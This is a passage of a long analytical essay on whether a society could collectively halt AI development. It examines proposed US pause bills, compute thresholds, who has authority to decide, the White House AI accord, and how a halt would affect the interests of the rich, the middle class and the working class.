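# Could a Society Decide Together to Halt AI Progress? Class Interests, Collective Action and the Leverage of Labour

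## What halting AI would mean, and the argument that it cannot be done

Calls to stop or pause artificial intelligence (AI) development go back at least to March 2023, when more than 1,000 executives, scientists and researchers signed the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Senator Bernie Sanders later copied a passage of the letter into the findings of his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill he introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. The passage is a series of questions about what "we" should do, including "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

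Most later appeals have the same subject. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, writes that "humanity must decide" how far to go with AI. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "soon society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI may become. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces his post in full. Altman did not name a body that would make this decision or explain how that body would enforce it.

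The everyday claim that "we" could choose to stop AI is true in the sense that AI progress consists largely of things people do and would stop if they all stopped. But someone who says "I could stop smoking" has the wish, the authority and the means to do so. With AI, the people who want a halt may not be the people who can order one, and those who order it may have no power over a laboratory abroad. OpenAI faced a related problem in 2023. Its *Governance of superintelligence* called for people around the world to decide democratically on the "bounds and defaults" of AI systems, a smaller question than whether to build them at all, but added, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism".

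### What counts as a halt

A halt, here, means a binding stop, temporary or permanent, to building AI systems more capable than today's.

"Today's" means the models on sale in December 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within a ten-day span in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi judged that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what its user wants. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a study of the company's own customers, found that between April and November weekly requests per active business user rose 3.5-fold for its most advanced models and 1.4-fold overall.

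A company's voluntary pause is not binding. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 and that Anthropic has put off its next big training run by at least six weeks, but either company can end its pause when it likes.

A halt to AI development differs from limits on deployment, which govern how people may use existing systems. A government could forbid employers to let AI choose whom to hire while laboratories went on training better models. Under a halt, existing models would stay in use but better ones would never arrive. Representative Greg Casar, who with Sanders sponsors a bill to pause advanced AI, says in Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." Aguirre argues on his essay's website, Keep The Future Human, that even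 with caps on computation, "Tool AI", meaning systems that people use as instruments, would still be an enormous industry. A halt would therefore not protect a worker whose job an existing model can already do. Harsh enough limits on deployment would also slow development, because sales of today's models help to pay for training tomorrow's.

A ban on new data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, would not immediately halt AI progress. Sanders's moratorium bill would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre, which includes any site where a company develops or runs AI models at scale. Under the moratorium itself, a laboratory could still train a more capable model in an existing data centre by running its chips for longer or finding better methods. The ban would begin to constrain AI companies once existing capacity ran short, and it would then limit everyday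 use of AI as well as research.

The motives differ too. Americans voted on roughly 45 local data-centre measures in the November 2026 midterm elections and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* attributes those votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because that finding combines the two subjects, it does not show a majority for or against a halt.

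Halts also differ in how they end. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence (roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental tasks) and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency is running and has written its rules. Congress would have to pass another law to lift the ban, but the pause would lapse once the agency had done its work, so whoever staffs the agency would control how long the pause lasts. A government could staff it slowly and extend the pause for years if it disliked AI, or hurry if it liked AI. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have backed something in between, a prohibition on superintelligence that stays until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and "strong public buy-in". That prohibition has no end date, and it is not obvious who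 would certify that the conditions had been met.

### Why a halt needs a number

"More capable than today's" is adequate as a definition but would be hard to enforce as a law. An inspector cannot test a system that does not exist yet, and experts could reasonably disagree over whether a finished one matches human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. A rule meant to stop a system from being built needs to be based on something the inspector can measure beforehand.

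The usual candidate is training computation, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. A developer can work it out before starting:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds of training

The House version of the Sanders and Casar bill sets its limit at 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a model above the limit, or release one they had finished but not yet released. A 2025 Senate bill sets the limit at 10²⁶, according to Congress Docket's summary. The difference determines which developers have to stop. A company with 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed,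 performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. It would reach 10²⁵ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, but could train for more than nine months before reaching 10²⁶.

Computation is an imperfect measure of capability, so a limit on it can be too loose or too strict. Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. If they halved it every year, then after three years a run of 10²⁵ operations would produce a model that takes 8 × 10²⁵ today, and a fixed limit would still allow that run. This is presumably why the House bill's sponsors want the limit adjusted annually. The limit can also stop a wasteful training run that would have produced a worse model than those already on sale.

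OpenAI has proposed a measure closer to ability itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the essay that accompanied Altman's post, the company suggests thresholds based on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. One takes a passage of N tokens (words or pieces of words), notes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and computes

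perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of ln p )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The score reflects something about the model, but it depends on which text the tester picks, and nobody can measure it until the developer has trained the model. A regulator could use perplexity to decide when to stop a developer from going further, but computation, though crude, is a more practical trigger for forbidding the start of a training run.

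### Three classes and three options

Whether a society could agree on such a rule depends partly on who would gain and who would lose. One old way to compare their interests is to group people by where their income comes from, regardless of their schooling, accent or what they call themselves. The rich live mainly from owning capital such as shares, firms, land and buildings. The middle class live mainly from well-paid skilled work, and the working class from lower-paid work, with little wealth to fall back on.

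Some people don't fit neatly into one of the three classes. A software engineer with a salary of $250,000 and $1 million in her employer's shares is middle class by her pay and a capital owner by her savings, and AI could move her pay and her savings in opposite directions. A retired bus driver has no wage to lose. He lives on a state pension funded by other people's taxes and on a pension fund whose investments he does not control. The owner of a bakery with four employees has capital in his ovens and his lease, but he works sixty hours a week and would earn nothing if he stopped. For people like these, it is safer to ask which part of their income a given decision would affect than to rely on their class.

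The choice itself has more than two sides. ZNetwork, a left-wing site, has published a thought experiment in which one person sits at a table with a three-way switch: AI continues as it is, AI pauses until an independent agency imposes an acceptable plan, or AI shuts down. For class interests a different cut is more useful, because "AI continues" covers two very different futures. The options from here on are these:

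- halt;
- continue with sharing, in which development goes on while governments tax the gains or spread ownership so that most people receive part of them;
- continue without sharing, in which development goes on and the gains stay with whoever the market delivers them to.

The last two options differ mainly because workers can't count on the gains reaching them automatically. *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make* (2024), a lecture in geopolitique.eu, explains why. Higher productivity makes workers richer only if it raises the demand for labour and that demand then raises wages. Both links held for much of the twentieth century, but the lecture also describes periods when each of them failed, going back to the technical advances of the Middle Ages.

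Actual proposals can fit more than one of the options. The data-centre moratorium would end only after Congress had passed laws to ensure, among other things, that the wealth from AI "is shared with the people of the United States". A senator could vote for it because he wants AI stopped, or because he wants to use a stoppage to get better terms for continuing it.

### The argument in six premises

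People who think a halt is hopeless rarely explain their reasons in full. Together, those reasons form an argument with six premises, each followed here by what would refute it.

1. A halt needs a body able to decide for everyone. *Refuted if* a few governments, each acting on its own territory, could stop every developer that matters.
2. The classes' interests diverge. *Refuted if* rich, middle-class and working-class people would all do better under a halt than under either way of continuing.
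3. Those who want a halt struggle to act together. *Refuted if* supporters build a large organisation that lasts and that members keep paying for.
4. Institutions and rivals can block it. *Refuted if* a halt becomes law in one leading country and its rivals stop too, or turn out not to matter.
5. Workers' power to force a halt comes from being needed. *Refuted if* workers with nothing to withhold have made owners or governments give way on something this large.
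6. AI removes that need, so owners can proceed without consent. *Refuted if* AI mostly makes people's work more valuable, or if building and running it goes on requiring people who can refuse.

These ideas predate the AI debate. The economist David Ricardo anticipated the second premise when he wrote that workers were not merely prejudiced in thinking machinery often bad for them. Skidelsky (2024), in *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse*, quotes him in an account of the Luddites, English handloom weavers who smashed power looms between 1811 and 1817. The government put the movement down by force and hanged its leaders or transported them to Australia. Supporters of the fifth and sixth premises could cite the Luddites as an early case, since the looms did the weavers' own work. But the case is weak evidence because the government also used force, and the story alone does not show whether weavers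 whom the mills still needed would have fared any better.

The fourth premise is the one politicians debate publicly. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump as saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and reports that he said the United States meant to keep its lead over China. It also reports Casar's acknowledgment that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. On the sixth premise, Aguirre warns on his site that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, would probably concentrate economic and political power in a few private interests that answer to nobody. He offers this as a reason to stop, but a pessimist can take it as a reason to think that nobody will be able to.

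The first four premises are reasons to expect that an attempt to halt AI through parliaments and treaties would fail, and the last two are reasons to expect that workers could not force a halt by withdrawing their labour. Refuting a single premise seldom defeats the conclusion, because the remaining obstacles can still prevent a halt. Even if all three classes wanted one, the Senate could block it or a Chinese laboratory could carry on.

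The argument also does not show that a halt is impossible. Groups that struggle to organise sometimes manage it, and a chamber that can block a law may let it pass. More importantly, the sixth premise is a forecast with no date. So long as AI companies and the rest of the economy still need people, the fifth premise counts in favour of a halt, because those people can withhold their labour. By thezvi's account, GPT-6.2 Astra has to be steered by somebody who knows what the job is for, so people are still needed in late 2026. If that changes, the workers with the most reason to want a halt will have just lost the means to force one.

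## Who would be doing the deciding

The argument that a halt is out of reach starts from the claim that it needs a body able to decide for everyone. When Altman wrote that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become, he could have meant any of four things:

- Most people prefer a particular outcome.
- The outcome is in everyone's interest, whether or not they prefer it.
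- A body with recognised procedures, such as a parliament, resolves on the outcome.
- Someone enforces that resolution on those who would rather ignore it.

Any of these can hold without the others. A majority can want a halt for years while no parliament votes on one. If advanced AI were going to kill everybody, a halt would be in everyone's interest, yet voters who doubted the danger might reject it. The governments that signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 followed proper procedure when they renounced war as an instrument of policy, but they gave nobody the job of enforcing the pact, and many were at war by 1941.

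People who say "we could just stop" are usually thinking of a poll or an argument about the common good, both of which an AI laboratory can ignore.

### When a group counts as an agent

The "we" in that sentence treats society as something like a person, who can want a thing and then do it. Some groups do behave like that. In *Group agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that certain groups are agents in their own right. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) lists companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities among their examples. On their account, an agent needs beliefs about the world, preferences about how the world should be, and a capacity to process both and act on them.

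Anthropic meets these conditions fairly easily. Its staff write down what the company believes about its models, its board sets goals, and its managers turn both into instructions that employees follow. Passengers on a bus don't meet them, even if they all want the driver to slow down. The American government is an agent most of the time, but the American people are one only through their government, and humanity has no government to act through.

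A group does not become an agent just by voting. Suppose a panel of three must decide whether their country should halt AI. All three agree that it should halt only if advanced AI is too dangerous to build now and rival countries would also stop.

| | Too dangerous to build now? | Would rivals stop too? | Halt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member A | yes | yes | yes |
| Member B | yes | no | no |
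| Member C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent, but the panel is not, because it accepts both conditions for a halt and then refuses the halt. The philosopher Carol Rovane credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with first demonstrating failures of this general kind, for votes on pairs of preferences. List and Pettit propose constraints on how groups vote, rather than concluding that groups must be irrational. The panel could vote only on the two conditions and let the answer follow, but it would then order a halt that two of its three members oppose. Or it could vote only on the halt and give up having a coherent set of reasons.

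This matters more for a halt than for a one-off decision such as where to build a bridge, because the group has to decide each year, with new evidence, whether to continue the halt. A group with no settled way of connecting its reasons to its decisions would struggle to keep a halt going, even without the problem of adding up votes over three options.

### Who gets a vote

Even if everyone accepts that a vote should settle the matter, someone must decide who may take part, which political theorists call the boundary problem. Arrhenius gives two examples in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. When Stockholm held a referendum on charging drivers to enter the city, only its residents could vote, though people in the suburbs regularly drove in and would have to pay. People in Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic voted on the Good Friday Agreement, while the British government represented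 the citizens of Great Britain. A unionist might have wanted a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have thought those boundaries arbitrary, even if both were sincere democrats.

Voting on who may vote does not solve the problem, because somebody has to decide who takes part in that vote too, and so on without end. The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot settle such disputes, because a democratic procedure needs an existing group to use it. Robert Dahl, who had complained in 1970 that the great writers on democracy almost totally neglected the problem, also thought democratic ideas could not give a definite answer.

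Arrhenius, who is less pessimistic, distinguishes democracy as an ideal from democracy as a method of making decisions. An ideal of who ought to have power can help people rank the available voting arrangements even if no practical arrangement satisfies it. Similarly, a utilitarian can believe that the best act is the one that produces the most well-being and still follow rules of thumb such as keeping promises, since nobody can calculate every consequence.

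The most popular ideal is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The idea goes back to a maxim of Roman law that what touches all must be approved by all. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) traces its recent history through Dahl's 1970 book and a 2007 article by Robert Goodin. Warren explains that the ideal is appealing because people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, and without one they are at the mercy of forces they can hardly control.

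Goodin's 2007 article followed the principle to its logical conclusion. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which in turn depends on who the voters are and which options they may consider, so nobody can list the affected people in advance. The safe course is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for most questions means nearly everybody on Earth. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) accepts that in an ideal world there would be no limit on who can vote, though he would still limit what they can vote on.

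One objection is that being affected by a decision is not enough to give someone a right to take part in it. ANU's *Thesis Proposal Review*, a summary of a philosopher's talk at the Australian National University, gives the example of Sherlock betting Mycroft £500 that Mary will accept John's offer of marriage. Her answer will affect Sherlock, but he has no right to any part in it. A deeper objection, in *Defining the demos* (2012), is that democracy is about people acting together, so only agents can have a vote, and some of those with interests at stake are not agents. On this view, theorists should worry less about who decides and more about what any decider is permitted to do.

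A third complaint is that the principle is unworkable. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* replies that the principle is a standard for judging who is owed inclusion and was never a plan for organising elections. The chapter also limits the relevant interests to essential ones in self-development and self-determination. That seems to me the right fix, or at least it deals with the Sherlock case, since his £500 is not essential to either.

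AI is a hard test even for the narrower principle. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population. A call-centre worker in Manila could lose her livelihood to a model trained in Texas, and a patient in Nairobi could owe his life to a drug that the same model helped to find. Neither votes in American elections, and both have essential interests in whether Americans halt. (Someone who has bought Nvidia shares for a quick profit is more like Sherlock.)

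Future people have the most at stake if AI could end human history or cure most diseases, and they cannot vote. Arrhenius mentions proxies, people who speak for those unable to take part. But present people would have to choose the proxy, and they would disagree about whether to appoint someone who fears extinction or someone who dreads a century without new medicines. The agency objection suggests that perhaps no majority may authorise a training run that gambles with the lives of people who cannot consent. A supporter of a halt who argues this way doesn't need a vote, but does need to show that the gamble is real. Opponents could answer that a permanent ban also imposes something on people who never agreed to it.

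The principle counts equally against Americans imposing a halt on the world by themselves and against a handful of companies going ahead with AI development by themselves. Anyone who rejects a halt because the world hasn't consented to it must also show that the world has consented to continued development.

### The bodies that exist

No existing body represents everyone whom AI affects. Several represent some of them, with very different powers.

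**The electorate** represents adult citizens. In the United States it cannot order a halt directly, because there are no national referendums. Voters can only choose between candidates, who also hold positions on other issues. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions William Lawrence, a newly elected representative from Michigan who called for a pause on AI development but built his campaign on opposition to local data centres. His voters may have wanted a pause, fewer local data centres, or both.

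**Congress** represents those voters by district and state, and has more enforcement power than anyone else on this list. The ban that Sanders and Casar propose would carry up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for firms. Congress can also delegate the decision to an official. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that its sponsors present as safety regulation, would let the Secretary of Commerce temporarily suspend work, one company at a time, on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary's power would extend roughly as far as American jurisdiction.

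**The president** in theory represents the whole national electorate, and he can act fastest. Without a statute behind him he has fewer penalties to impose, but he can apply pressure in other ways. In November 2026 Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. Lau and colleagues recount that the board reversed itself within a week, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. A president who wanted a pause could presumably make similar calls. The public might not learn what he had asked for. In September, for example, a coalition had to write to the White House to request the text of its framework for reviewing advanced models, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

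**A company's board** answers mainly to its shareholders. It can stop its own laboratory immediately but has no authority over others. **A company's staff** represent only themselves, but a laboratory cannot run without them for now. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he was back within days. The staff overruled the board, but they did so to keep the company going as before.

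**A citizens' assembly** is a group of ordinary people, chosen largely by lot, who hear evidence and make recommendations. It should represent the classes roughly in proportion, since about ten in every hundred members would come from the richest tenth of the population, but it cannot enforce its recommendations. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended liberalising the country's abortion law, but parliament had to call a referendum, and voters had to pass it, before the law could change.

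**An international body** comes closest to covering the people AI affects, but it would normally represent their governments rather than the people themselves. The United Nations Security Council can bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can block its decisions. A new treaty body would probably rely on the same governments to close a laboratory. The Sanders and Casar bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements.

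The bodies that represent people best, then, tend to have the least power over laboratories. That isn't quite enough to defend the argument's first premise, since a few governments could still stop the main developers without speaking for everyone. The rest of the world would get a halt that others had chosen for it, and I think many people who say "we could decide" would be uncomfortable with that if someone put it to them plainly.

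### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which resembles a collective decision about AI. Each company undertook to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the accord on possible next steps: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

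Of the four meanings of "society decides", the accord does best on common interest, since it is hard to see whom a competent audit would harm. The signatories did not ask the public what it preferred or follow any procedure that could bind anyone else. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump compared the accord to a constitution, but a constitution creates offices and settles who can overrule whom. The accord doesn't even appoint a common auditor, and it specifies no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

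Enforcement is weaker still. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. On 3 December officials and the companies met to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. The dates are an improvement, but a company that misses one will face only embarrassment and perhaps the president's annoyance.

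The signatories don't look much like a group agent either. They have promised to meet regularly and agree on standards, but they have no rule for handling disagreements, and they may already disagree about what they have done. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

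Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. No Chinese company signed. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out that the text is written as if on behalf of everyone who trains or deploys advanced models, and that far more companies deploy them than train them.

If the same seven people had signed a pause instead, they could have stopped several of the world's most advanced laboratories in an afternoon, which no parliament has done. But any of them could have restarted the next day, and Microsoft and the Chinese laboratories could have carried on throughout. The signatories might also have ended up in court, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. Crowell & Moring report that private plaintiffs have already sued over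 the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A statute could remove that risk and make the pause binding, so even a pause agreed at the White House would need Congress to secure it.

### Whose preferences Congress follows

Congress represents rich, middle-class and working-class voters on paper. *Testing Theories of American Politics*, published in 2014 by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known attempt to measure whom American policy follows in practice. Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked national samples whether they favoured a policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and among people richer than nine in ten (the 90th percentile). They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change, and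 whether the government made it within four years.

Each group's views predicted policy when Gilens and Page looked at that group alone. When they put all three groups into one statistical model, the views of middle-income people no longer predicted policy. A larger number below means the chance of a policy change rose more with that group's support.

| | Alone | All three together |
| --- | --- | --- |
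| Median-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

A policy change had about an 18 per cent chance of adoption when one in five affluent people favoured it, and about a 45 per cent chance when four in five did. Newspapers took this to mean that America was an oligarchy.

Critics reanalysed the same data. *When Do the Rich Win?*, by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that majorities of the affluent and of the middle agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, about 90 per cent. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the original model was prone to understate the middle's influence by a wide margin, partly because the two groups' opinions are so closely correlated. He also found that when they strongly disagreed, each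 got its preferred outcome about equally often. Peter Enns argued that the two groups tend to rank policies in much the same order even where their levels of support differ, so a government that listened only to the affluent would still give the middle most of what it wanted.

Gilens and Page had anticipated part of this, writing that ordinary citizens often get what they want because they happen to agree with people who have influence. I find the critics convincing on how rarely the two groups disagree, but less so on the tally of wins. Most proposed changes fail, so a group that opposes a change usually "wins" without anyone having listened to it, and a 47 per cent success rate can owe a lot to luck. Supporters of a halt can't count on that luck, because they are asking for a change. Gilens and Page found that even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, it happened only about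 43 per cent of the time.

The study is also weaker evidence about the rich than its reputation suggests. An American household at the 90th percentile, such as two teachers late in their careers or one engineer, had an income of about $146,000 in 2012. Most such people live from well-paid work and so belong to the middle class as defined here. Pollsters reach too few people who live mainly from capital to measure that group's preferences. Owners are represented in the data mostly through business lobbies, which Gilens and Page found to have nearly twice the influence of mass-membership groups such as unions.

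## What each class would gain or lose from a halt

Even a Congress that faithfully followed ordinary voters would order a halt only if they wanted one. The argument's second premise is that they won't agree, because the interests of the rich, the middle class and the working class differ.

A person's actual interest is whatever would leave her better off, counting her pay, savings, health and safety. Her perceived interest is whatever she believes would leave her better off. A paralegal who thinks her job is safe may oppose a halt that would have saved it. Another paralegal, who expects to lose her job, may support a halt that would deprive her father of a new heart drug. A common interest is an outcome that leaves everyone in a group better off than the alternative, though not necessarily by the same amount.

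Whether a class would gain from a halt depends on the alternative. A warehouse worker might do better under a halt than if AI progress continued and the gains were not shared, but worse than if they were shared. Refuting the premise would require a halt to be better for every class than either alternative.

### Shared danger and unequal gains

The best reason to think that everyone has an interest in a halt is that nobody, however rich, would survive some of the outcomes that AI researchers fear. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published on 30 September, 73 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

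Most people also want to stay needed, because a job brings in money and gives them some bargaining power with employers and governments. This matters less to the rich, who can live without anyone needing their labour.

But a halt would deprive people of things they want. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) reports that medical research was the only one of 13 areas in which more Americans expected AI to do good than harm, by a margin of 41 percentage points. A halt would also mean giving up some economic growth and cheaper services, although people could keep using existing models.

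These gains matter more to some people than to others, so people differ in how much danger they would accept to get them. Suppose that a person's life under a halt is worth 1 to her. If AI continues, there is a probability p that it kills everyone, and otherwise it makes her life better by a fraction g. She should prefer a halt when

(1 − p) × (1 + g) < 1, which means p > g ÷ (1 + g)

A comfortable 35-year-old who expects AI to improve her life by 5 per cent should want a halt if p is above about 5 per cent. Someone with a fatal illness, for whom new medicine could triple the years he has left, should accept a risk of up to 67 per cent if he cares only about himself. A halt serves both of them only if p is above 67 per cent. Someone who cares about her grandchildren, or about people not yet born, would accept less risk than the formula implies.

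In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk people could rationally accept in return for faster growth. If doubling their consumption always adds the same amount to their satisfaction, they could accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for fast enough growth. If extra consumption adds less to satisfaction as people get richer than this assumes, the acceptable risk is far smaller, though it rises again if AI also lengthens lives. This suggests that the rich have less reason than the poor to take this risk for more money but just as much reason to take it for longer lives, so age and health may divide people more than class does.

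If the danger were high enough, the premise would fail because all three classes would do better under a halt. At a lower level of danger, whether a person would do better depends on their income, savings and health, which vary a great deal within each class.

### The rich

The Federal Reserve estimates that in 2025 the richest tenth of American households owned about two thirds of household wealth, and the poorer half owned about 2.5 per cent. Excluding workplace pensions, the richest tenth owned nearly nine tenths of the shares that households held, and the poorer half owned about 1 per cent. If a halt reduced the value of those shares by $100, the richest tenth would lose almost $90 and the poorer half about $1.

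The rich have the most money to lose from a halt, but their losses would depend on what they own. The founder of an AI laboratory could lose most of his fortune. The owner of a translation agency might be glad that the models would stop improving, and a landlord may hardly notice unless the halt changed her tenants' incomes. An investor with a diversified portfolio would lose on chipmakers but recover some of that on companies that AI would otherwise have ruined.

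Even some of those with the most at stake financially want AI to slow down. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. They may fear the technology, or they may want rules that also bind their competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart.

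### Owners who need customers

Owners might also want to block AI because AI would impoverish their customers. Saint-Paul (2025) models this in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*.

In the model, everyone buys one unit of each good in a fixed order of need, starting with the most basic, until their money runs out. Anyone can make any good by an old method that costs 1 per unit. For each good, one owner also has a modern method that costs 0.5 per unit but requires a fixed team of skilled staff. He charges 1, because at any higher price somebody using the old method would undercut him, and he keeps the difference.

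AI then replaces the skilled staff. Each owner saves the cost of his team, but all the owners do this at once, and skilled workers now earn 1 from ordinary labour, like every other worker. At a price of 1 per good, people can buy goods only up to rank 1. If dishwashers are at rank 1.2, the dishwasher maker has no customers, even though its costs have fallen.

A tax on profits, which the government pays out equally to all workers, would bring his customers back. If the tax takes a share t of profits, the highest rank that people can afford is

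labour income ÷ (old cost × (1 − t) + new cost × t) = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5t)

A tax of one third raises each worker's income from 1 to 1.2. The makers of goods up to rank 1.2 each earn 0.5 per worker, or 0.6 in all, and a third of that is the extra 0.2. The dishwasher maker wants the tax set at this rate. Nobody could afford a dishwasher at a lower rate, and a higher one would cost him money for the benefit of firms further up the ranking. The maker of bread, at rank 0.8, wants no tax, since people buy his bread anyway.

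Owners could instead block AI, so that skilled workers keep their jobs and keep buying dishwashers. If half of all workers are skilled and earn 0.2 more than the ordinary wage, Saint-Paul's formulas give the following profits (per worker in the economy) and incomes.

| | AI blocked | AI, no tax | AI, tax of one third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bread maker's profit | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Dishwasher maker's profit | 0.17 | 0 | 0.33 |
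| All owners' profits together | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Skilled worker's income | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary worker's income | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The outcome depends on how the owners exercise their power. If the dishwasher maker decides for everybody, he chooses AI with the tax. He blocks AI only if the government cannot collect enough tax. At a maximum tax of 20 per cent, for example, people could afford goods only up to rank 1.11, so he prefers the 0.17 he earns without AI. If the bread maker decides, he allows AI and sets the tax at zero.

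If the owners lobby instead, each offers a politician money for the policy he prefers, and she chooses the policy that brings her the highest total. Saint-Paul proves that this is the policy with the largest combined profits. That policy is AI with no tax, because the makers of basic goods can outbid everyone else, and many of the higher-ranked goods then stop being mass-produced. But if popular pressure makes a tax of one third unavoidable, combined profits under AI fall to 0.40, and the owners pay the politician to block AI. In this example, they do so once they expect a tax above about 18 per cent.

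However, lobbying can preserve the ban on AI whatever the tax if each owner also gets a fixed benefit, such as prestige, just from staying in business. Here that benefit would have to be worth more than 0.25 to each owner, half of what he earns from AI without a tax.

The results rest on strong assumptions:

- Only owners have political power.
- AI replaces all skilled work and no ordinary work.
- Each owner uses AI in his own firm, so nobody in the model makes a living by selling it.
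- There are no foreign customers.
- The government cannot block AI and redistribute income at the same time.

The third is the most damaging, because the companies that sell AI and chips would probably be the biggest spenders in a real lobbying contest over a halt. The blocking in the model is also closer to a limit on deployment than to a halt. A halt would have the same effect only if today's AI models cannot yet do that work.

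Saint-Paul offers little evidence that real owners think this way. He cites a news report on the March 2023 open letter, which Elon Musk signed, but the letter was about the dangers of AI rather than lost customers. The model is mainly useful here for showing that owners' interests can conflict, and that some owners might want a halt more if they expected AI progress to otherwise continue with sharing.

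### The middle class

Skilled workers have more reason to worry about AI than they did about most earlier machines. Pew Research Center estimated in 2023 that workers in the jobs most exposed to AI earned $33 an hour on average, compared with $20 in the least exposed. But "exposed" covers both a translator whom AI replaces and a surgeon whom it helps to read scans.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) separates these cases with a model that sorts workers by role rather than schooling. **Replaceable workers**, such as routine coders, legal clerks and customer-service staff, compete directly with AI, so their wages fall as AI gets cheaper, even while the economy grows. Wages for **builders of AI**, such as machine-learning engineers, grow faster than the economy because other industries have to compete with AI companies to hire them. Wages for **everyone else**,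 including doctors, teachers and nurses, rise in line with the economy.

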